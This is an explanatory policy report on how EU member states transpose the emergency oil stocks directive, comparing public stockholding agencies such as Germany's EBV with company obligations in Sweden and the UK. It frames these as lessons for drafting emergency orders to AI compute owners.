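# National oil stock laws in the EU: public agencies, company obligations, and what they offer for emergency orders to AI compute owners

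## What the directive requires and what it leaves to national law

Emergency oil stocks are reserves of crude oil and fuels that a country keeps to replace missing supplies for a time if imports fail. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2009) requires every EU member state to keep them. A directive is an EU law that sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to write the national law for it, a step known as transposition. This directive requires each state to have a certain quantity of oil ready for use at any time. A state may hold the oil through a public agency, order companies to hold it, or combine the two, and member states have made different choices. Anyone drafting a law that lets a government order the owners of AI computing capacity to stop or reduce their work at short notice would face the same choices. Such a law would also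 depend on private companies acting quickly with their own property, and European states have been writing oil laws of that kind for more than half a century.

### Why states keep emergency oil

Oil made up 38% of the EU's energy mix in 2024, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and most of it comes from abroad. The Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Emergency Oil Stock Legislation* (2008), which prepared the present directive, judged drawing on stocks the easiest and fastest way to bring a large volume of oil to market in a shortage. It found the alternatives more limited. Few EU states produce oil, and most of the producers have little or no spare capacity. Speed limits save only a little oil, and campaigns for public transport take time to work. Switching to another fuel helps only where the equipment allows it, and most transport equipment does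 not. No member of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of oil-consuming countries, switched fuels after Hurricane Katrina cut American supply in 2005.

Oil stockpiling requirements are older than the EU. Britain introduced them in 1917 and France in 1925. In 1968, five years before the first oil price shock, the European Communities required their members to keep stocks equal to 65 days of domestic consumption of gasoline, middle distillates (diesel, heating oil, kerosene and jet fuel) and fuel oil. They raised this to 90 days in 1972. In 2008, officials called the 90-day level "arguably arbitrary" and thought it probably came from tradition rather than risk analysis. The French rule of 1925 had required the industry to keep a quarter of the past year's deliveries, or about 91 days' worth. In 2002 the Commission proposed raising the level to 120 days and letting the EU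 decide how to use the stocks, even when a disruption was only feared. It withdrew the proposal after failing to persuade the European Parliament and the Council.

The IEA was founded in 1974, after the first oil price shock. It adopted the existing 90-day figure but measured it against net imports, so that members with their own oil, above all the United States, could hold less. Most EU states therefore have two stockholding duties, but the same barrels generally count towards both, so they do not have to hold 180 days of stocks. The IEA's Governing Board can also decide on a collective action, in which members release stocks jointly.

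The European Commission gave two main reasons in 2008 for keeping a separate EU duty. First, nine of the 27 member states were then outside the IEA, and most of them seemed unlikely to join soon. (By 2017 the number was eight, out of 28.) Second, a small or local disruption can hurt a few countries badly without moving the world market, so it may never trigger collective action by the IEA. In January 2007, for example, a dispute between Russia and Belarus halted the Druzhba pipeline and cut supplies to many refineries in the EU.

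The EU and IEA stock rules had also been poorly coordinated. When the IEA called its collective action after Hurricane Katrina, some member states did not know whether EU law allowed them to let their stocks fall below the required 90 days. It did, but the Commission took some time to announce a formal derogation. The 2009 directive made clear that a member state may use its emergency stocks to carry out an IEA decision.

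### What the Commission found wrong with the old rules

In spring 2008, EU member states reported oil stocks of 143.4 million tonnes, equal to 119 days of consumption. But officials doubted how much of that oil a government could obtain in a crisis.

Part of the problem was working stocks, the oil that refineries and depots need for daily operations. Some states counted these towards the emergency reserve, although a company that sold such oil in an emergency might have to stop its own plant. Some administrations apparently lacked full knowledge of these stocks. Six states relied entirely on oil that private companies had to hold, which the companies typically kept with their commercial stocks. A further 11% of the EU's emergency stocks consisted of tickets, contracts under which a company reserves oil it owns for someone else to use in a crisis. Hardly anyone had experience of calling on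 a ticket in a real disruption.

The European Commission concluded that what matters is how much oil is really available, which depends more on the kind of national system than on the number of days in the law. All 90 days might be available where the state or an agency had to own the oil, but there might be less where companies held it alongside their own stocks. The evidence for this ranking was mostly indirect. The Commission could check only the figures that states sent in, with some help from IEA reviews and infringement cases, and the 2005 release had used less than three days of stocks on average. The case for public ownership rested largely on plausible reasoning about control, rather than on an observed failure of a company-based system.

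A weak national system was also a problem for other states, because any buyer in the internal market can buy the oil a state releases. A state with a cheap and unreliable system can therefore rely on neighbours that have paid for a good one.

Some of the governments and companies that the Commission consulted wanted all emergency oil to be government-owned. Others thought this unnecessary and wanted each state to fit the system to its own circumstances. Most, including those who favoured full government ownership, opposed keeping emergency oil in separate facilities, because shared facilities make it cheaper to replace ageing fuel and are close to the industry's transport links. The Commission analysed a centralised system with compulsory public ownership as one of its options, but the Council did not adopt it. Instead, the Council tightened the rules on counting and control and left each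 state to decide how much of the oil, if any, should be publicly owned.

### How much oil a state must hold

Article 3 sets two minimums for the stocks kept for a state's benefit, and the state must meet the larger one at all times. The first is 90 days' worth of net imports and the second is 61 days' worth of inland consumption, both at the average daily rate. The consumption test is there for countries that produce oil, which have small net imports and would have to hold very little under the import test alone.

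Take an invented country that consumes 180,000 barrels a day, produces 80,000 and imports the other 100,000.

- Import test: 90 × 100,000 = 9.0 million barrels
- Consumption test: 61 × 180,000 = 10.98 million barrels

The second figure is larger, so it binds. When a state counts its emergency stocks, it must take 10% off the total, so this country has to store 10.98 ÷ 0.9 = 12.2 million barrels to comply. If it produced nothing and imported all 180,000 barrels a day, the import test would bind at 16.2 million barrels and the country would have to store 18 million. The consumption test binds when net imports are below 61/90 of consumption, or about 68%.

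The example leaves out the conversions into crude oil equivalent. For inland consumption, the state adds up only a list of main fuels, from gasoline to fuel oil, and multiplies the sum by 1.2. It multiplies net imports of refined products by 1.065 and reduces crude imports by an allowance for naphtha, a light product that the chemical industry uses as a raw material. Stocks go through similar conversions before the state deducts the 10%.

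The 10% deduction has been contentious. It came from the IEA, which uses it to allow for oil that nobody can extract, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank. Two thirds of respondents to a 2016 Commission consultation considered it no longer justified. They argued that the directive already obliges states to keep all emergency stocks available, so a deduction for unavailable oil contradicts it. Annex III, which governs the counting, weakens this objection because it still lets states include tank bottoms and working stocks, the category that had worried the Commission in 2008. It does exclude military stocks and oil in pipelines, in service stations and in tankers at sea. The flat deduction has roughly the effect that a stricter definition might have had, but it applies equally to states whose oil is all accessible and states whose oil is not.

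The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2018/1581* (2018), which states have had to apply since 1 January 2020, revised the calculation but kept the 90 and 61 days and the 10%. The obligation is based on the previous year's figures, but states need time to collect them and adjust, so for the first part of each year they use the figures from the year before that. One of the revisions moved the switch to the newer figures from 1 April to 1 July. For instance, a state's obligation was based on its 2024 imports or consumption until 30 June 2026, and on those of 2025 from 1 July.

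The other change lets every state choose among the same three ways of deducting naphtha. The old formula switched methods when naphtha made up more than 7% of refinery output, so the obligation of a country close to that threshold could jump from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to security.

### What is fixed and what is open

On quantity the directive is exact. On the organisation behind the quantity it sets limits and leaves most of the design to the states.

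| Matter | Fixed by the directive | Left to national law |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the oil | No more than one stock agency per state, which must be non-profit | Whether an agency, companies or both hold it, and in what shares |
| Who pays | An agency may not charge companies more than the full cost of its services | Whether the money comes from taxes, levies or the companies themselves |
| Passing the duty on | Companies with a stockholding duty may delegate at least part of it | Limits and conditions, above a guaranteed minimum |
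| Availability | Stocks must be accessible and open to verification at all times; the state keeps a register of place, quantity, type and owner | How the state inspects, and what powers its inspectors have |
| Release | The state must have procedures and a contingency plan | Which authority gives the order, and in what legal form |
| Penalties | They must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" | Their kind and size |

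Under Article 11, a member state that delegates stockholding keeps all its own obligations, so it breaches EU law if its companies fall short. The companies' duties and the penalties both come from the national act that transposes the directive. A badly drafted act can therefore leave a government with a duty under EU law to maintain oil stocks but no effective way to obtain the oil from anyone.

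Control over releases is also divided. According to Euronews' *Who controls Europe's emergency oil* (2026), national leaders order releases, the IEA coordinates volumes worldwide, and the Commission acts as the link between them.

### Transposition and the 2017 evaluation

Member states had until 31 December 2012 to change their laws to comply with the directive. Those outside the IEA that imported all their oil had two more years to reach the full quantity, and had to hold 81 days of net imports in the meantime. The Commission issued written guidance in October 2012, less than three months before the general deadline.

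Many states were late in transposing the directive into national law. The Commission opened 21 infringement proceedings for non-transposition between 2013 and 2015, according to the European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2017). It closed all of them once the states had completed their legislation. The Commission also had the laws of all 28 member states checked against the directive, with special attention to the calculation of the stockholding duty, the availability of stocks, delegation and emergency procedures. These checks finished in September 2015 and raised doubts about how states had transposed the rules on availability and cross-border delegation. The Commission was especially concerned that most states had not fully implemented Article 20, on emergency procedures. It decided to finish its evaluation before raising possible breaches with the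 governments concerned.

Transposition moved some states towards public stockholding. Five changed their type of system, including two that went from company obligations alone to a mixed system and two that went from a mixed system to an agency. The agencies' share of emergency stocks rose from 49% in January 2013 to 55% in December 2014. Across the EU, the new rules raised both the obligation and the stocks that counted towards it by about 5%.

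The evaluation covered 2009 to 2016 and drew on a contractor's study. The contractor ran two online surveys, with 109 and 69 respondents, and interviewed 37 people from industry, stock agencies and national administrations. It also prepared six case studies and held two workshops. The Commission separately held a public consultation, which received 59 responses. Of the consultation's respondents, 80% thought the directive had improved the availability of stocks and 7% thought it had not. Just under 70% answered favourably on physical accessibility, meaning whether the oil can reach users in time.

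These figures measure confidence, mostly among respondents with a stake in the system. The 59 respondents included 15 national governments and ten of the 23 stock agencies, and about a third had to hold stocks themselves. The European Commission acknowledged that it had no quantified baseline from 2008 and found little academic work on the subject. No national court had yet referred a question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

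It nonetheless found the directive effective, still relevant, consistent with other EU energy policy and worth having alongside the IEA's rules. It reached no firm conclusion on whether the benefits justified the costs. It rated the uncertainty about effectiveness as "medium to high", partly because validated data were missing and partly because the system had never faced a major supply disruption, the only real test of whether the stocks were ready for use. The survey results are therefore weak support for any one national design over another. The technical amendment on dates and naphtha followed in 2018, but the Commission did not propose stronger reserves of diesel and kerosene until 2 December 2026, as reported in Europa Press' *Bruselas propone reforzar las reservas de diésel y queroseno* (2026).

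## Giving the duty to a public agency

A state that doubts whether companies will have oil ready in a crisis can have a public body buy and keep it. The directive calls such a body a central stockholding entity (stock agency for short). Germany and Ireland both had one before 2009, organized quite differently, and the directive's rules are flexible enough to allow both.

### One agency without a profit objective

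Under Article 7 a state may set up one stock agency and no "other similar body". The agency can have its seat anywhere in the EU, and it must act in the general interest and not for profit. It does not count as an economic operator, the directive's term for a company on which a state may impose a stockholding duty. Its main purpose must be to acquire, maintain and sell oil stocks, but it may also do other work. Hungary's agency, for example, stores 1.2 billion cubic metres of strategic natural gas.

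Only the agency may be given the power to buy and sell specific stocks, the publicly owned fuels that Article 9 regulates. But a state or its agency may delegate the management of stocks, for a fixed period, to a company or to the member state where the oil is located. That company or member state may not delegate the task further.

In countries where companies also have a duty to hold stocks, they may want to pay the agency to take it over. It is the only such agency in the country, so the Council of the European Union added some protection for its customers. The agency must publish at all times how much of each product it can take on, announce its terms at least seven months ahead and treat all companies alike. It may ask for a guarantee, but it may not require payment before the stocks exist.

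### Specific stocks and the 30-day threshold

Specific stocks must consist of finished products, belong to the state or its agency and be held in the EU, whereas ordinary emergency stocks can be crude oil and can belong to anyone. Article 9 lists 14 permitted categories of specific stock, from gasoline, diesel and jet fuel to bitumen and paraffin wax. Crude oil is excluded because these stocks should match what a country needs in a crisis, and crude must be refined before vehicles or generators can use it. The same tonne of diesel may count both as specific stock and towards the general obligation.

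Holding specific stocks is voluntary. A state that holds them chooses the product categories, which together must make up at least 75% of inland consumption, and commits to holding the same minimum number of days' supply of each.

Suppose gasoline accounts for 22% of a country's consumption, diesel and heating oil for 48%, and jet kerosene for 9%. The first two add up to only 70%, which is too little, so the country must also include kerosene, bringing the total to 79%. If it then promises 30 days, it must hold 30 days' consumption of each, and holding 40 days of diesel does not make up for holding only 20 days of kerosene. The state publishes the level in the EU's Official Journal and commits to it for at least a year. It may fall below that level only briefly, while it replaces old stock.

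Two further duties apply only to states below the 30-day level. A state that has not committed itself to at least 30 days of specific stocks for the whole calendar year must keep at least a third of its total obligation in finished products, whoever owns them. A state that holds less than 30 days must also report to the Commission by the end of each January. In the report, it must analyse how it ensures that its emergency stocks are available and accessible, and document how it would control their use in a disruption.

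The reporting duty has been a weak incentive. Only a few states sent their reports when the directive first applied in 2013, and the European Commission had to raise this with the rest. Compliance then improved, but in 2017 some governments still seemed reluctant to comply.

### Germany: a public corporation with oil companies as members

Germany created its agency, the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), in 1978. A committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, backed the plan unanimously. EBV would take over the companies' stockholding duty, except for a base quantity that refineries would still have to hold. Its members' contributions would cover the cost. The committee expected public budgets to lose only about 15 million Deutschmarks a year, in tax that EBV would not have to pay.

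Germany's Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV) is a federal corporation under public law, but its members are oil companies. According to an EBV membership guide, a firm based in the EU, Switzerland or Norway joins automatically when it first imports gasoline, diesel, light heating oil or jet fuel into Germany, or produces them there. A member cannot resign, and its membership ends only after a calendar year in which it has stopped importing and producing these fuels.

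The Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV) had 94 members at the end of March 2025, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2024/2025*. Each member has at least one vote, and larger contributors have more. Of the 94 members, 73 had one vote, seven had two to five, six had six to ten, and eight had more than ten. The eight largest members held at least 183 of the 351 votes, or 52%, even if every member in the two middle groups had the maximum for its group.

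The members' meeting adopts the accounts and elects people to the advisory board, which supervises the management board and sets the contribution rate. Industry associations nominate the members of the two committees that advise both boards.

The state keeps the decisions that matter most in a crisis. The statute fixes how much oil EBV must hold. The economics ministry checks that EBV acts lawfully and must approve its contribution rate, with the finance ministry's agreement. Only the economics ministry can order a release, which it does by ordinance. On 17 March 2026 it allowed EBV's stocks to fall below the statutory level by 400,000 tonnes of crude oil, 150,000 tonnes of diesel and a quantity of jet fuel (*Sechste Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). EBV offers released oil to its members first, in proportion to their contributions.

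Statistics that divide Europe's oil stocks between agencies and industry count EBV's oil as public. This is correct in terms of legal form and the power to order a release, but internally EBV resembles a compulsory club of the companies that would otherwise hold the oil.

Its finances are simple in outline. EBV borrows to buy oil and storage sites, and uses the contributions for running costs and interest. Every member pays €3.56 a tonne on the fuels it imports or produces. This brought in €248.5 million in the year to March 2025, and EBV planned to keep the rate for the following year. In a breakdown of the diesel price on 30 March 2026, en2x's *Realitaetscheck Kraftstoffmarkt* (2026) put the contribution at 0.3 cents out of 228.6 cents a litre. (en2x is the German fuel industry's association.)

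EBV's long-term debt was €2.21 billion in March 2025, owed to 95 lenders, mainly insurers and banks, at an average interest rate of 2.78%. EBV had paid €3.83 billion for the oil. Its lenders have unusual legal protection because EBV cannot become insolvent, only an act of parliament can dissolve it, and the federal government would then take over its debts. The rating agency Moody's gives EBV its highest grade.

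### Ireland and Hungary

Ireland's National Oil Reserves Agency (NORA) began in 1995 as a private limited company, according to NORA's *Information Pack*. The *National Oil Reserves Agency Act 2007*, in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, provides for the transfer of a state oil company's share in NORA to the minister. NORA is still a company in form, but it answers to a minister rather than an assembly of importers. The minister's department tells it each year how much oil to hold. The act gives NORA power to borrow and has a separate section on releases in cases of particular urgency, according to the list of its provisions in FAOLEX, a UN database of national laws.

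Outside oversight follows the same pattern. Ireland's state auditor examines NORA's accounts every year. In the Netherlands, a senior official approved the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of COVA, the Dutch stock agency, on the minister's behalf. A private firm audits EBV's accounts, which then go to the member companies.

NORA's income comes from a levy on disposals (in practice, sales) of oil products. The rate rose from 0.476 cents a litre to 1 cent in November 2007 and 2 cents in October 2009, according to NORA's *EU & IEA Obligation*. A parliamentary answer published by Ireland's Oireachtas (2015) put the levy's yield at €120.4 million in 2013 and an estimated €118.4 million in 2014. Two cents is almost seven times what a German driver pays, but since 2020 the Irish levy has also helped finance a climate fund, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

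The Irish levy has also become part of fuel-price policy. The government reduced it temporarily in 2022 along with fuel duties, according to The Irish Times' *Value of fossil fuel subsidies dropped 6% last year* (2025). The Irish Statute Book's *National Oil Reserves Agency (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), signed on 26 March, again set aside the 2-cent rate from 1 April, for a period the minister may extend. Cutting a levy is popular when fuel is expensive, but the agency may also be selling oil then, which it will later have to replace. In Germany, EBV's advisory board has to initiate any change of rate.

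Hungary's agency, the Hungarian Hydrocarbon Stockpiling Association (HUSA), is an association of companies. Companies that import or produce oil products must belong to it and pay its fees, which in this respect makes it closer to EBV than to NORA. HUSA publishes its stock levels monthly. Its *Mobile Volume of Strategic Stocks in 2025* (2025) shows that they stayed between 90 and 96 days throughout the year.

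The three agencies keep very different mixtures of oil.

| Agency and date | Crude oil (million tonnes) | Finished products (million tonnes) | Share of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBV, held on 31 March 2025 | 12.70 | 8.23 | 39% |
| HUSA, held on 31 January 2026 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 56% |
| NORA, minimum for 2025 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 96% |

The figures for Ireland come from NORA, which holds part of its stock in other EU countries and part as tickets. Crude oil is much more useful to a country with many refineries, such as Germany, than to Ireland, which has one.

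In March 2026, the month of the German ordinance, HUSA's stocks fell from 91 days to 44, according to HUSA's *Mobile Volume of Strategic Stocks in 2026* (2026). Gasoline stocks fell by 80% and gas oil stocks, which include diesel, by 73%, while crude oil stocks fell by only 8%. One month in one country is weak evidence, but it fits the reasoning behind Article 9 that countries draw on finished fuels first. By the end of June, total stocks were back up to 82 days.

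### What public ownership gains

The main argument for an agency is control. In the preamble to the directive, the Council of the European Union reasoned that public ownership of a substantial part of the stocks should improve control and transparency, at least for that part. A company with a stockholding duty has its own uses for the oil, and its creditors may have claims on it. An agency has no customers to supply in normal times, and specific stocks are immune from seizure. When the government orders a release, it does not have to find out which companies have the oil or persuade them to release it.

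EBV comes close to this ideal in terms of ownership. In March 2025 it owned 97% of the oil it counted, and companies reserved the rest for it under contract. But it rents almost all its above-ground tanks from other firms, and a separate company runs its caverns. When it releases oil, it relies on the oil industry's ordinary transport and distribution. Even with public ownership, then, getting the oil from storage to filling stations takes private cooperation.

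EBV deals with this partly by inspecting depots. In 2024/25 it visited 117 rented depots, nearly all of those it used, and checked 519 storage contracts. It objected to irregular stock levels in two cases, and in two others it found that companies held less oil than they had reported as reserved for EBV. These are EBV's own figures, but they suggest that an owner with a few storage contracts per depot can keep track of its oil.

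It is easier to show that agencies are transparent. Hungary's agency, HUSA, publishes how much diesel it held at the end of each month, and Germany's, EBV, publishes a report showing how much is stored in each German state. The directive does not require comparable disclosure for oil that companies hold. Companies' emergency stocks appear in a national register, but the state may withhold their locations even from the Commission until the Commission carries out a review.

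The second advantage is for small importers, whose burden Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already considered in 1971. A trader that imports 10,000 tonnes of diesel a year into Germany owes EBV €35,600. If it had to store 90 days of its own imports, it would need about 2,470 tonnes, which would tie up €1.7 million at an assumed price of €700 a tonne, before any rent for tanks. A large refiner keeps stocks and tanks anyway, so the same rule would cost it less per tonne sold. A flat contribution per tonne removes this difference.

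The German rate makes the agency model look somewhat cheaper than it is. Contributions and related income covered only 91% of EBV's expenses in 2024/25, and 70% the year before. For 2025/26 it planned expenses of €301.5 million and contributions of €253.1 million, with the rest to come from other income and €26.3 million of reserves. EBV also owns a lot of oil that it bought cheaply long ago, at an average of about €190 a tonne. A new agency would have to buy at today's prices, so it would need a higher levy or more debt to hold the same number of days of stocks.

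### What it costs and where it can fail

The most visible objection is debt. EBV's loans fall due in stages until 2041, but its member companies expect the stockholding obligation to decline markedly from 2027 at the latest. As the obligation shrinks, EBV has to sell oil at the market price, and if prices were low, it might still be repaying loans for assets it no longer had. It also has to pay for closing caverns it no longer needs. The federal government would have to cover the debts if EBV could not, so taxpayers bear the final risk, even though the scheme has almost no effect on the budget in normal years.

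EBV's finances have held up well so far. In 2024/25 it earned €508.9 million from selling stocks, most of which it no longer needed because its obligation had fallen. It repaid €187.5 million of debt and took out no new loans. If companies held the stocks instead, they would have to raise the money themselves, and few could borrow as cheaply as EBV, which has Moody's top rating. The objection is therefore stronger against a new agency that has to buy oil at high prices while demand is falling than against EBV.

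Storage is EBV's largest expense, at €135.9 million in 2024/25, or 48% of the total. Rented caverns cost €17.7 million and all other storage €118.2 million. Most of the crude is underground, largely in EBV's own caverns, while the products are mainly in tanks. Finished fuels are the most useful stocks in a crisis, but they cost more to store than crude. The European Commission reported in 2017 that storage facilities for products cost on average 25% more than those for crude.

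Companies can save money by keeping emergency oil in tanks they already run, but an agency can rent space in the same tanks, so it would not necessarily store oil less efficiently. EBV, for example, stores some of its products with other firms' oil. Comparing the cost per tonne under each system would help to settle the question, but the Commission's contractor could analyse storage costs in only four countries. It found that most states had seen no major change since 2009. Some had paid substantial one-off costs to adapt the type or volume of their product stocks, but those involved were unwilling to give details. In the Commission's consultation, 48% of respondents called the costs of the directive high or very high and 8% called them low, but a majority considered them proportionate.

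An agency may also put oil where storage is cheap rather than where refineries and drivers need it. The German figures give some support to this concern. Lower Saxony, which has large salt caverns, holds 85% of EBV's crude oil. As its obligation fell, EBV also gave up rented storage at the refineries in Schwedt and Karlsruhe, at opposite ends of the country. However, EBV's table of locations doesn't include pipelines, so crude stored far from a refinery may still be able to reach it.

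Since 2012, Germany's federal government and states have required above-ground stocks of finished fuels in each of five supply areas, which roughly match the surroundings of the main refining centres. Each area must have at least 15 days' consumption of gasoline, and the same of diesel and heating oil combined, ready for immediate use. A drafter who chooses an agency would be wise to copy this rule, because Article 7 does not require stocks to be spread evenly.

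Finally, an agency concentrates the system in one organisation. EBV manages about 20 million tonnes of oil with the equivalent of 24 full-time employees, and four cavern sites hold 11.5 million tonnes of it. A cyberattack on EBV's office or an accident at a cavern could affect a large part of Germany's reserve at once. If companies held the oil instead, one firm's failure would matter less, but the government would have to direct many more firms quickly.

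EBV rehearses releases regularly. In November 2024 it ran an exercise through an outside backup data centre, with staff working online for the first time, and reported that all processes and systems worked. This is evidence that EBV could handle the contracts and allocations without its own computer centre. It does not show whether depots could pump and load the oil fast enough, and EBV warns that it might have to rent extra tank space at some sites to get released oil out. EU rules on cybersecurity and on critical infrastructure now also impose duties on stock agencies.

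### How far Europe has moved towards agencies

The agencies' share of emergency stocks rose during transposition from 49% to 55% by December 2014, which is the best evidence that governments came to prefer this model. Because this is a share of oil rather than of countries, a change in one large state can affect it more than changes in several small ones. The European Commission saw "some tendency" towards agencies in the changes to national systems, which is a fair description given that only four of 28 states had moved that way.

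The Commission's figure is twelve years old. Britain, which left the whole duty with companies, was still in the EU then, so its departure alone will have raised the agencies' share of the remaining stocks. The figure also includes stocks held by corporations such as EBV, whose member companies vote on its affairs.

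## Putting the duty on companies

A government can order oil companies to keep the emergency stocks instead of having a public body borrow money and buy the oil. The directive puts the duty on states, but states typically pass it on to refiners, importers and traders, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in April 2026. A company obligation needs little money from the treasury, but it requires rules setting how much oil each company must hold and from what date. These rules differ a good deal between countries.

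### Working out what each company owes

Most of these laws start with the companies that bring oil into the national market. These refiners and importers are few, so a state can supervise them more easily than thousands of filling stations. But a law that covered only sellers would miss large users that import their own fuel. Spain therefore also requires consumers and distributors that import fuel to hold stocks, according to CORES (2026), the Spanish stock agency.

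The next choice is how much oil a company must handle before the duty applies. Britain directs companies to hold stocks if they supply more than 50,000 tonnes of oil products to its market in a calendar year, according to the UK government's (2014) response to a consultation. Denmark's 2012 act, in the legal database Retsinformation, sets a much lower threshold of 1,000 tonnes of crude oil equivalent and exempts companies that only reprocess waste oil.

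A threshold spares small firms, but a company that crosses it owes stock on all its sales at once. At the British rate for importers, 58 days, a company that sells 49,000 tonnes a year owes nothing, while one that sells 51,000 tonnes owes about 8,100 tonnes of stock. A drafter could avoid this jump by exempting the first 50,000 tonnes of every company's sales. The state would then have to require more days of stock on the remaining sales to reach the same national total.

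For a company above the threshold, the calculation is simple:

stock owed = sales in the reference year × number of days ÷ 365

This calculation has to wait until the reference year ends, so the duty always lags behind the market. Companies also need notice, because they may have to buy oil or rent tanks. British law leaves the notice period to the minister, who can direct a company to bring its stocks to a given level within a specified time.

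When an agency holds the stocks, customers pay through a published levy or contribution. Under a company obligation, each firm finances its own stock and tries to recover the cost in its fuel prices. How much it recovers depends on its competitors, who may have cheaper storage or no duty to hold stocks.

### Sweden

Sweden has no stock agency. The IEA's *Act on Oil Stockpiling*, a summary updated in January 2025, lists importers and distributors as the holders of the country's emergency stocks, along with any state authorities the government designates. The Swedish Energy Agency (Energimyndigheten) supervises them. The agency's *Emergency oil stocks* says Sweden relies on industry because the products stay fresh and can reach the market quickly.

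According to the IEA's *Sweden's legislation on oil security*, Swedish law places the duty on importers of crude oil or oil products, and on companies that buy fuel from an importer and sell at least 50,000 cubic metres of it in Sweden. The IEA mentions no minimum for importers. The duty depends on what a company sold or consumed, so an importer that burns the fuel itself is still covered.

The authorities have to know who imports fuel, which is harder within the EU's internal market than at a customs border. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2012:873) om beredskapslagring av olja* (2026) therefore requires the tax agency to give the Energy Agency data on fuel from other EU states when the Energy Agency needs them for supervision. The data come from the EU's computer system for tracking goods subject to excise duty.

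The Energy Agency sets the stock each year as a percentage of the company's sales and consumption in the previous calendar year. The storage year runs from 1 July to 30 June. For 2025/26 the rate was 27.5% for each of four fuel groups: petrol, jet kerosene, diesel with light heating oil, and other heating oils. The decision setting this rate, Energimyndigheten's *Lagringsprocentsats för lagringsåret 2025/2026* (2025), is dated 28 April 2025, about nine weeks before the duty began. A company that sold 200,000 cubic metres of diesel in 2024 therefore had to hold 55,000 cubic metres from July 2025 to June 2026.

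The 27.5% rate is equivalent to 100 days, which is the stock needed to cover 90 days of net imports after the 10% deduction (90 ÷ 0.9). The agency recalculates the rate so that the companies' stocks add up to the national obligation. Energimyndigheten's *Lagringsprocentsats för lagringsåret 2022/2023* (2022) gives a petrol rate of 26.2%, or 96 days, for 2022/23. Sweden has no stock agency to make up a shortage, so it relies on this adjustment to stay compliant.

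The weak point is that each company's duty depends on its sales in an earlier reference year. A company that starts selling fuel in January 2025 has no sales from 2024, so it doesn't have to hold any stock until July 2026. If an established supplier fails in August, its share of the national stock may be missing until at least the following July, when the duties of the firms that took over its customers begin to rise.

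Companies have some freedom over what they store and where. Crude oil may make up at most two thirds of the stocks, and a company may keep up to 30% of its stocks abroad with permission.

A company that holds too little stock pays a daily charge. Energimyndigheten's *PM Grunder för beräkning av lagringsavgifter* (2025) gives the example of a firm short of 1,000 cubic metres of petrol worth SEK 6.51 million. Interest at 4.25% comes to SEK 758 a day. The firm also pays a surcharge of 300% of the interest for each of the first ten days, 400% for the next ten and 500% after that. It would owe SEK 3,032 for one day and SEK 72,769 for 21 days. The surcharge doubles for any shortage the company did not report.

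This charge is probably enough to deter a firm from holding too little stock in normal times, but it is small compared with movements in the oil price. A thirty-day shortage would cost about SEK 114,000, or 1.7% of the value of the petrol. A firm that sold its reserve at a peak and bought it back a month later would profit if the price had fallen by more than 1.7%. The charge also falls with interest rates, regardless of how badly the country needs the oil. Sweden's Oil Crisis Act provides a stronger deterrent, since an intentional or negligent breach of the stockholding duty can lead to up to six months in prison. A drafter who relies on a charge alone would do better to link it to the price of the fuel than to interest rates.

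### The United Kingdom as a member state

Britain also left the whole duty with companies. The Energy Act 1976 already gave the government the necessary powers, and a 2012 order transposed the directive. The minister then sent each company a binding direction. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Post Implementation Review of the UK's Transposition of the EU Oil Stocking Directive* (2015) describes how this worked. Refiners had to hold 67.5 days of their supply and other suppliers 58 days. A third of the obligation had to be petrol, diesel and aviation fuel.

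The 9.5-day difference dated from a 2006 review. Before that it had been 19 days, according to the UK government's *Consultation on Levels of oil stocking obligations on UK companies*. It was originally based on the different amounts of oil that refiners and importers need to keep operating. Refiners could meet the higher rate partly with oil they had anyway. This suggests that some of the oil Britain counted as a refiner's emergency stock was oil the refinery could not easily give up.

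The two rates were too low to meet the EU requirement. Britain's obligation was 61 days of consumption, or 67.8 days after allowing for the 10% deduction. If refiners supplied 60% of the market and importers 40%, the average would be 0.6 × 67.5 + 0.4 × 58 = 63.7 days, about four days short. If refineries closed and the refiners' share fell to 40%, the average would fall to 61.8 days. Even a market supplied entirely by refiners would have fallen slightly short, and suppliers below the threshold contributed nothing.

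This mattered less before 2013, because Britain could also count commercial stocks that companies held beyond their duty. The directive ended that. At the same time, several refineries closed and importers took over part of their business. DECC acknowledged that Britain was not complying and expected the gap to widen. In October 2015 it consulted on four ways to reset the levels, some of which would have ended the difference between refiners and importers. According to the UK government's *Levels of oil stocking obligations on UK companies*, the government shelved the plan after the EU referendum and promised a new consultation once it knew its obligations outside the EU.

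British companies had wanted an agency instead. In 2014 the government agreed in principle that an agency owned and run by the industry, with compulsory membership, might work better than separate obligations. It did not want a public body, because that would add to government spending. But in August 2014 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, issued guidance under which such an industry agency would count as a public body. Ministers gave up the idea in October 2015. The national accounting rule seems to have influenced the decision more than any comparison of how the two systems would perform in a crisis.

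The review also cites a study that DECC commissioned in 2010, which put the cost of the whole British company obligation, then 10.3 million tonnes, at £481 million a year, or £47 per tonne stored. If companies passed on the full cost, this would add somewhat less than a penny to the price of a litre of fuel. The study projected that the annual cost would reach £696 million by 2023 as domestic production declined.

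Actual market prices were much lower. The directive increased Britain's obligation by 237,000 tonnes, which DECC valued at £2.5 million for 2015, or about £11 a tonne, using the prices companies paid for tickets. A ticket price is the cost of reserving a little more of the oil that somebody already holds, and diesel and jet fuel were plentiful at the time. Ticket prices would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of building a whole national reserve.

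Britain has not had to comply with the directive since the start of 2021, but it still requires companies to hold oil stocks. As an IEA member, it must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. In March 2023, refiners and former refiners had to hold 67.1 days of stocks, and importers and wholesalers 58 days, according to *Compulsory oil stocking obligations* (2023), an article in the trade magazine Fuel Oil News. The government recalculates the obligation every year and raised it in July 2024, according to its *DUKES 2025 Chapter 3* (2025).

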